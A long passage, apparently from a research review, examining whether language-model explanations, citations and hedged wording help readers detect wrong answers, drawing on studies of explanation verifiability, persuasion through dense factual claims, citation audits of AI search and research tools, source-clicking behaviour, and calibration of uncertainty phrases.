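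The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations let people verify an answer, and they already knew each study's results. The test would be fairer if independent judges who had not seen the results made those decisions. Most of the failures also involved highlighted words or lists of influential factors rather than the fluent paragraphs a chat assistant writes.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested fluent explanations on two very different tasks, one of which used logic questions from the LSAT. Each of 80 students answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. One group of twenty saw only ChatGPT-5's answer. A second group also saw its explanation, a third also saw a human expert's explanation, and a fourth also saw the probability ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

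| What came with ChatGPT-5's answer | Students' accuracy | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

This is the best result for language-model explanations in any of these experiments. The model's explanations made students agree with it more often when it was right and correct it more often when it was wrong. Only that group did better than the 60% the model scored by itself, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

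The other task was a set of visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, did not improve accuracy over the bare answer. In one version, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%. Their confidence on a 5-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 to 3.81, so the explanation raised only their confidence. In a larger comparison, students who saw Claude's explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, against 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. Cohen, Feng and Bloch claimed in an earlier abstract that explanations made people substantially less able to recover from AI errors on these puzzles, but they report in the later version that the difference was not statistically significant.

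Fok and Weld's theory would predict this contrast between the two tasks. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each sentence of the explanation against the passage. To check a sentence about rotating shapes, the reader first has to turn it back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest much the same, but note that the studies also differed in the models and the quality of the explanations, so they can't say which difference mattered.

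The LSAT result also needs repeating with more people, since it comes from ten questions and 20 students per group. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the error-correction result is significant. In a much larger study using similar problems, Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries of a model's reasoning did not increase the number of correct answers. An explanation written for the reader may be easier to check than a summary of the model's reasoning, or the smaller study's result may be due to chance.

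### Scoring an explanation

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a standard score for what they call error verifiability, which is how far an explanation enables a reader to tell whether the answer it supports is right. The calculation has five steps:

1. A rater sees a question and a model's answer, without the explanation, and judges whether the answer is right.
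2. A rater sees the same question and answer with the explanation, and judges again.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four cells, by whether the answer is really right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the explanation.
4. For each cell, they work out the share of correct judgements with the explanation.
5. They average the four shares, giving each cell equal weight.

The table below applies this to invented values for one set of explanations and to two readers who don't use explanations.

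| The answer is | Without the explanation, the rater | Example | Reader who accepts everything | Reader who never changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted it | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected it | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Rejected it | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Accepted it | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.775** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The example's score is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.95) ÷ 4 = 0.775. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Equal weighting matters because, if the model is right 90% of the time, ordinary accuracy would give that reader 90% even though they caught no errors.

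The score does not completely isolate the explanation's contribution, because it also reflects the benefit of looking twice. A rater who is right 80% of the time on each look, with random mistakes, would score 0.8 even if the explanations were useless. Real mistakes are less random, since a person who misreads a problem once will often misread it again. Still, the score is more reliable for comparing two explanations of the same answer than for comparing two models.

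Zhu and colleagues used the language models GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as raters. They tested whether the models could stand in for people by asking 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with explanations and eight without. The students were right 80.9% of the time with explanations and 83.6% without. The difference is four judgements out of 152, so it doesn't show that explanations helped or harmed them.

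Agreement between the models and the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, though it is usually called moderate. The figure is for model raters that could reason briefly before judging an answer alone, but not before judging one with an explanation. Zhu and colleagues used the same setup for the rest of their work. They compared the models with people only on mathematics, so it is unknown how well the model raters stand in for human readers on factual questions.

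### Are a better model's errors easier to catch?

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In direct preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF that needs no separate reward model, they adjust it to favour answers that raters preferred over those they rejected. The full process raised Tulu's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 32% to 88%.

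Zhu and colleagues conclude that this training improved accuracy but not error verifiability. Their clearest evidence comes from wrong answers that raters had accepted without an explanation. Tulu's explanations led raters to judge 71.7% of these arithmetic answers correctly after supervised fine-tuning, but only 60.2% after preference optimisation. They suggest that preference optimisation made every explanation more fluent, removing clues that had exposed errors.

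The detailed results are more mixed than the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues report results for both models on four sets of questions, making eight comparisons. The overall score rose in all eight from the untrained text predictor to the finished assistant, by 0.05 to 0.13. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, it fell only on school arithmetic.

The separate results for right and wrong answers are better evidence than the overall score that preference optimisation can make errors harder to catch. After preference optimisation, explanations led raters to miss more of the errors they had caught without them, by 2 to 6 percentage points in all eight comparisons. Explanations also led raters to accept more of the right answers they had rejected without them, again in all eight. Preference optimisation therefore seems to have made explanations more persuasive whether the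 answer was right or wrong. The gains on right answers usually outweighed the losses on wrong ones, so the average went up even though some errors became harder to catch.

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and found that the more accurate ones tended to score lower. On school arithmetic, Qwen3 was right 98% of the time and scored 0.653, while OLMo2-7B was right 75% of the time and scored 0.760. The difference came mostly from wrong answers. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which had 90% accuracy and the highest score on competition mathematics.

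Stronger models fail on harder questions, and that alone could lead readers to catch a smaller share of their errors. Suppose a weak model gets 25 questions out of 100 wrong, 20 of them easy and 5 hard, while a strong model gets only the 5 hard ones wrong. Suppose also that readers catch 80% of errors on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, whichever model wrote the explanation. They will catch 17 of the weak model's 25 errors, or 68%, but only 1 of the strong model's 5, or 20%. The strong model's explanations will look far more misleading, even though they mislead readers no more often on questions of equal difficulty.

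The same problem affects the comparison between training stages. Tulu got 34% of the arithmetic questions wrong after supervised fine-tuning and 18% after preference optimisation, so the errors left at the later stage were probably the harder ones. Sorting answers by how the rater judged them without the explanation corrects for this only partly, because it splits the questions into just two groups. The raters were also small, cheap models, which may struggle with questions that a larger model got wrong. The strong models made so few errors that half of their score depends on a handful of answers. Qwen3, for example, got only about four of the 200 arithmetic questions wrong.

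A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models got wrong and measure how often readers caught each model's errors. Until someone does this at scale, the evidence supports only the conclusion that making a model more accurate does not guarantee that readers will catch a larger share of its remaining errors. It is unclear how much the writing contributes to this. The cause may matter little to someone relying on the assistant, because the errors that reach them are hard to spot either way.

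### Changing what the explanation contains

Rewriting explanations more clearly did not consistently help, which suggests that clumsy presentation is not the main obstacle. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in fewer words, without changing the reasoning. On school arithmetic, every rewrite lowered the score for all three models they tried, by up to 0.08. On other questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.04. Rewording the least confident explanations to sound uncertain usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and rewording all the explanations this way worked about as well.

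People's preferences are not a reliable guide to which format best helps them catch errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants explanations by GPT-5 in six formats, some with a planted error such as a wrong sum or a false premise. The most popular format, with 26% of the votes, was a plan followed by the steps that carried it out. With this format, participants wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the flawless explanations and found the faulty step in 57.1% of the flawed ones. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which got 22% of the votes, the figures were 7.7% and 95.5%.

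Those percentages come from very few judgements. Each participant looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, so each format received about 50 judgements, split between flawed and flawless versions. False alarm rates of 19.2% and 7.7% would correspond to 5 and 2 out of 26. Lim and colleagues also added errors to factual explanations in only two of the formats, so the test differed between formats. Because participants saw flawed and flawless versions of the same problem, they could have found an error by noticing that two versions disagreed.

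Zhu and colleagues built a method that uses disagreement between answers to help readers catch errors. They gave a model several other answers to the same question and asked it to note where these differed from the original. The model then rewrote the original explanation to point out the doubtful steps, without changing the final answer. In mathematics, this raised the score for all three models on both sets of problems, by 0.02 to 0.08, mostly because raters caught more errors. On factual questions, the change ranged from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.04. Zhu and colleagues think the results differ because two calculations can visibly conflict, while a factual explanation is a series of separate claims that each need outside evidence.

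For factual questions, they therefore used an outside checker. A model split the explanation into separate claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each one, and the first model inserted a visible note beside any claim found to be wrong or unverifiable. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09 for every model and both sets of questions. Only model raters judged these rewritten explanations, so the benefit to human readers is unknown. The gain is also hard to call an improvement in explaining, because the notes only report a stronger model's verdicts, and a developer with access to that model could use it to correct the answer.

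Giving readers arguments for and against an answer requires neither other samples nor a stronger checker. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour something similar in medicine, where a model would set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. How well this works would depend on the quality of the objections. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the answer to a calculus problem is correct, but the case against it lists possible mistakes, such as computing an integral as −1 instead of 1, none of which the answer contains. A model could write objections like these about any answer. An objection helps more if it identifies a step where the answer goes wrong, or where two attempts disagree, because the reader then has to check only that step.

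## Specific claims and citations that readers leave unchecked

A reader who knows which step to doubt has little to check, but most explanations don't identify that step, and some make dozens of claims. In the largest experiments on persuasion by language models, the most persuasive text was full of specific claims. A reader could check any one of them, but few would take the time to check them all. People who worry about fluent text often picture vague text instead, like Answer B on honey, which rules out almost nothing.

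### What a partial check finds

Suppose an explanation contains 25 claims and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take 75 minutes, while reading the explanation takes two or three. Most people would check two claims at most. If five of the claims are false and the reader picks two at random, the chance that both are true is 20/25 × 19/24, or about 63%. The reader therefore has about a 37% chance of picking at least one false claim.

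| Claims checked | Time | Chance of meeting at least one of the five errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 minutes | 36.7% |
| 3 | 9 minutes | 50.4% |
| 5 | 15 minutes | 70.8% |
| 9 | 27 minutes | 91.8% |
| 21 | 63 minutes | 100% |

Checking two claims is about as likely to reveal an error in a short text with the same error rate. If one of its five claims is false, the reader has a 40% chance of finding it and can check the other three claims in nine more minutes. The reader of the long text would need another 69 minutes to check the remaining 23 claims, at least three of which are false. In the 63% of cases where that reader's two checks find no error, the reader may also trust the rest of the text more, although it still contains all five errors.

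Checking the claims that the conclusion depends on is more useful than checking claims at random. In Answer A, for example, the conclusion depends more on the water activity of honey than on the enzyme. But readers need some knowledge of the subject to pick out those claims.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that verifying misinformation with software agents cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it with language models.

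### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a conversation with a language model persuasive. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts, which told it, for instance, to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to present facts and evidence. They then used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the claims' accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, the search-enabled version's ratings correlated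 at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The prompt for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The density of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training, such as GPT-4o. However, the researchers assigned prompts rather than numbers of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change other things about the text.

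Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted for facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than ten and 78% were accurate. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying those figures gives between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The invented text with 25 claims and five errors is therefore quite realistic.

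The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points but it did not become more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that models persuaded people more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against the model that beat them. The models averaged 294 words per reply and about 37 claims per conversation. Checking those claims at three minutes each would take 111 minutes, while the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. When the researchers held the models to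 roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

That limit changed the number of words, the speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, to fewer than five per conversation. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and were no more persuasive.

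Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might persuade people more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did when they had little at stake. Only the last would mean that people were judging by form rather than content. The data cannot separate these explanations, but judging by content would not have protected people much either, because the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

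Five to ten months later, the models had kept 14% of their effect on people's opinions and the human persuaders had kept 5%. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, so this is evidence against the idea that the amount of text simply stopped people from thinking.

### Citations as a sign that text is checkable

A citation makes a claim easier to check only if the cited page supports the claim and the reader opens that page. Even if the reader never opens it, the citation can make the text look well supported.

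*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced the standard way to measure citation quality. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. For example, an answer about honey might have four sentences, each making one statement. The first cites two pages that each fully support it, the second cites a page about honey that lacks the figure in question, the third cites nothing, and the fourth cites a page that fully supports it. Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. An engine could raise its recall by citing many more pages after every sentence, but its precision would fall if most of those pages didn't support the sentence.

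Thirty-four human annotators applied these measures to four search engines that wrote their own answers, using 1,450 queries for each engine in February and March 2023. They also rated how helpful and informative each answer was on a 5-point scale.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
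| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Liu and colleagues found that, on average across four engines, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The engine with the least accurate citations was rated the most useful, and the engine with the most accurate citations was rated the least useful. The paper reports a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and usefulness, and concludes that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the engines' averages reproduce that correlation, so it apparently compares the four engines rather than thousands of individual answers. The engines' usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points.

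Liu and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the pattern. Bing Chat copied closely from the pages it cited, so its sentences usually matched them, whether or not they answered the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. An engine that strayed further from its sources could write something more relevant but less well supported. Liu and colleagues also stress that a verifiable statement can still be false, because the cited page can be wrong.

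### Working links, missing support

Newer systems can search the web many times and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models at this. For the eleven from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the specific facts attributed to them only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who checked only whether a linked page looked relevant would usually be satisfied.

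When researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links worked and pages stayed on topic more than 92% of the time throughout.

Some of the apparent failures may come from the method. A language model judged the citations, and it marked a fact as unsupported if the page contradicted it or if the verdict was uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. Other audits give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

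The measured accuracy of citations depends on how an audit treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. Counting partial support as support would raise the first figure to 84.1%. When another model judged the citations, the unsupported share fell to 10.6%. Partial support also makes errors harder for readers to catch, because they may find half of a claim on the cited page and stop looking.

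These differences rule out a direct comparison with 2023, so it is unclear how much citation accuracy has improved. These audits also tested models that are no longer the newest. It is safer to conclude that a working, relevant link is weak evidence for the specific claim beside it.

### How often readers open the sources

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries with citations that appear above search results, so people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected 3,481 of them on health questions. They averaged 283 words, and those with citations averaged 8.5 sources, while another 327 had none. At three minutes per source, checking the citations for one answer would take about 25 minutes, compared with little more than a minute to read it.

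Readers rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of users and found that they clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They also ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one. Many of these people probably wanted only a quick fact or ignored the Overview, so a missing click doesn't always mean that someone failed to check something important.

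People with a reason to check also open few sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students clicked on references most often in ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%, yet their satisfaction mostly averaged above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which most participants never opened a source.

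Readers who click a citation may not be checking the claim. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users were very slightly more likely to click a citation in reports that a language model had rated as high quality. If users clicked mainly because they doubted a claim, one would expect more clicks in the lower-rated reports. Some users probably click because they want to read more.

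### When checking is worth the effort

Leaving sources unopened could be laziness, or it could be a reasonable decision about time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer. A simple version of the rule, which assumes that a check always finds the error, is that checking is worthwhile when:

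chance the claim is wrong × cost of acting on the error > cost of checking

A three-minute check costs a reader $1 if she values her time at $20 an hour. If she thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, she should check it only when an error would cost her more than $20.

This rule uses the reader's own estimate of the chance of error, which a citation may lower. Suppose a link cuts the check to one minute, or 33 cents of her time, but also leads her to put the chance of error at only 1%. She should then check only when an error would cost more than about $33. The link makes checking faster but also makes her less likely to check. This would be efficient if citations deserved that much trust, but the audits suggest that many don't.

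Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall. In the hardest mazes, participants who saw the route accepted wrong answers less often. In easy mazes the route made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, because people could solve those themselves with little effort. They had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes but did not find one.

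The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. Both versions described the same route, but written directions take much more work to follow. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, with 114 participants, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

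The researchers suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for the explanation to help, but their theory can fit almost any result if "hard enough" is defined after the results are known. Participants had also practised with feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes, and a wall in a maze is obvious once someone looks at it. A person reading about medicine may have neither advantage. The experiments still show that the rate at which people accept wrong answers varies, and that making errors easier to see can matter more than adding information.

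### Why more detail can make checking harder

Readers leave both empty and overloaded text unchecked. More time would not help a reader of Answer B, because it says too little to check. Time is the main obstacle to checking an answer with 25 specific claims, and a patient reader with the right access could find every error.

Asking for more detail can help when an explanation is empty, but only up to a point. If Answer B gave the acidity of honey, the reader could test it with pH paper. Adding twenty more figures from the research literature would add an hour to the check, yet it would raise the answer's score on a simple count of claims. The extra figures may also be less reliable. When Hackenburg and colleagues prompted GPT-4o for facts, it went from making fewer than ten claims per conversation, 78% of them accurate, to more than 25, 62% of them accurate. Inaccurate claims rose from about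 two per conversation to roughly nine or ten. The prompt was designed to win an argument, so an ordinary request for detail may reduce accuracy less.

Asking for more sources carries a similar risk. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI research systems, measures citation thoroughness as the share of possible accurate citations that an answer includes. An answer can score higher by citing five pages for a sentence that one page already supports, which gives the reader more links but no new reason to believe the sentence.

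Shortening the text has the opposite danger. If a model cuts the figures and keeps the general statements, the answer becomes more like Answer B and gives the reader less to check. A shorter version of Answer A would have to keep the water activity and acidity, but could omit the enzyme.

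## Hedges and calibration

A reader who has time to check only two of 25 claims would most like to know which two to doubt. Hedges can mark those claims with little extra effort, but only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Otherwise, hedges make the whole text sound cautious without helping the reader choose which claims to check.

### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant is perfectly calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it answers ten questions, attaches "90% sure" to every answer and gets six right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Attaching "60% sure" to every answer would make it perfectly calibrated, but the reader still wouldn't know which four to doubt, because the right and wrong answers would all have the same stated confidence. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is called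 discrimination, and here there would be none.

Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They measure discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

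Here are four invented assistants that each get six answers out of ten right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 30 points | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 points | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 points | 0.71 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 37 points | 1.00 |

The last assistant is badly overconfident, but a reader who noticed the pattern could find every error by checking the answers marked 85%. With the assistant that uses 80% and 40%, a reader who checked the five answers marked 40% would find three of the four errors, compared with an average of two from checking five answers at random.

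Putting "probably" in front of all ten answers is like attaching "60%" to each of them. The hedges may be well calibrated, if readers take "probably" to mean about 60%, but they don't help readers decide which answers to check. A text can therefore hedge every sentence and still give readers no information about where its errors are.

### What a hedge can report

Some hedges express a level of confidence. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure what keeps the enzyme inactive in undiluted honey", a reader can't tell from that sentence alone whether the hedge is well calibrated. The reader would have to check many answers to find out whether the assistant is wrong more often when it writes "I'm not sure" than when it doesn't.

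An assistant can also hedge by describing a dispute among experts. For example, it could say with complete confidence that "reviewers disagree about whether acidity or a lack of free water keeps the enzyme inactive," and a reader could check that claim by reading two reviews.

Other hedges only protect the writer, such as "the outcome can depend on the particular honey and on storage conditions" in Answer B on honey. Naming those honeys or conditions would make the claim checkable, as in "honey with more than about 17% water may ferment".

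The word "may" can serve any of these purposes, so a count of hedges is a poor measure of how honest a text is about its weak points. Asking a model to "express uncertainty" has the same problem, because a few protective phrases would satisfy the request.

### What readers know and what the model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025.

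GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. For the exam questions, the researchers measured a model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They selected 350 exam questions for each model and 336 trivia questions, spread across the range of confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, PaLM 2 got 50%, and the small GPT-4o got 63%.

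The 301 participants lived in the United States and mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. Each read explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence. Of these, 122 saw the model's ordinary explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that were long, short or reduced to the answer, each opening with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers assigned these versions without regard to the model's actual confidence.

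| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (AUC)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
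| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. With ordinary explanations, it was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, but only 0.024 for GPT-4o. The discrimination gap, which compares how well the model's confidence and the readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, was large for all three, at 0.144 to 0.188. The models' internal confidence separated them fairly well, while readers did only slightly better than guessing. Participants who thought they knew a subject were not reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones than other participants.

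Readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may explain some of readers' overconfidence in GPT-3.5, which got 63% right on the full exam set and 55% on the selected questions. It can't explain much of their overconfidence in PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about the same on both sets, or why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

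Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC for this ability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is A", and the evidence was against a real difference.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5 they kept "not sure" at 65% confidence or below, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. The table's rows for matched wording use these ratings. Both gaps were narrower than with ordinary explanations, though readers still discriminated less well than the models' internal confidence did.

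No participant therefore used an assistant that always hedged honestly. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which inflates the result. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice, because readers' AUC averaged over all the cut-offs tried for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. The improvement was similar among another 81 people, who saw ordinary explanations rewritten to sound more or less sure.

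In the main experiment, the hedges also changed the content of the explanations. The prompt asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so some explanations included reasons for doubt. One short explanation of a physics answer began with doubts about option A and ended with D as the correct answer. Readers may have reacted to contradictions like this as well as to the words "I am not sure".

Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They went along with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge can warn readers about an answer without giving them a better one, so much of its value depends on whether they can check the answer.

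### Do models' hedges follow their confidence?

Steyvers and colleagues used prompts to control the hedges, but an ordinary assistant hedges without such instructions. Its hedges may not match its confidence. One reason, the researchers suggest, is that once a model has committed to an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

In 2024, Gal Yona and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model's wording matches its confidence, and found that commercial models did poorly on two sets of short factual questions. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Liu, Yona and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and scores each from 0 to 1 on decisiveness and confidence. Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, as judged by another language model. Confidence is roughly the share of 20 further answers to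 the same question that support the claim. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average difference between the two.

They give the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the claim that he is a politician scores 1.0 for both decisiveness and confidence, and the date scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.9 for confidence. The differences are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the faithfulness score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

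The researchers average the scores over equally weighted levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, even if it is usually confident. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often didn't hedge even when their repeated answers disagreed. With the best simple instruction for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence worked better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%.

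A hedge that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still mislead readers if that confidence is misplaced. If a model wrongly gives the pH of honey as 9.2 in all 20 repeats, it scores full marks for faithfulness when it states the figure without a hedge. Hedges help readers find errors only if the wording matches the model's confidence and the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

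Liu and colleagues conclude that methods that improve the link between confidence and truth can weaken the link between wording and confidence. Two of the three methods they tried produced very low faithfulness scores. For GPT-4o-mini on one set of questions, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and 0.21 with the other. But even the worst possible wording would score 0.25 if answers were spread evenly over all levels of confidence, so the two methods probably bunched the confidence estimates together. The drop therefore need not mean that the wording became less honest.

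A model could also use hedges consistently but give them its own meanings. It might write "perhaps" when 80% of its repeated answers agreed and "I think" when 50% did. People don't use the words that way, but a reader who learned the model's meanings could still interpret them. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then averaged each model's confidence in the sentences that contained a given phrase.

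Average confidence differed little from phrase to phrase. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was typically 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, although confidence in individual answers generally covered the whole scale. The confidence behind a given phrase also varied with the kind of question.

The ranking of the phrases by confidence was more stable, but for most models much of this stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when unhedged sentences were excluded. Readers of such a model can learn something from whether it hedges, but little from whether it writes "perhaps" or "I think".

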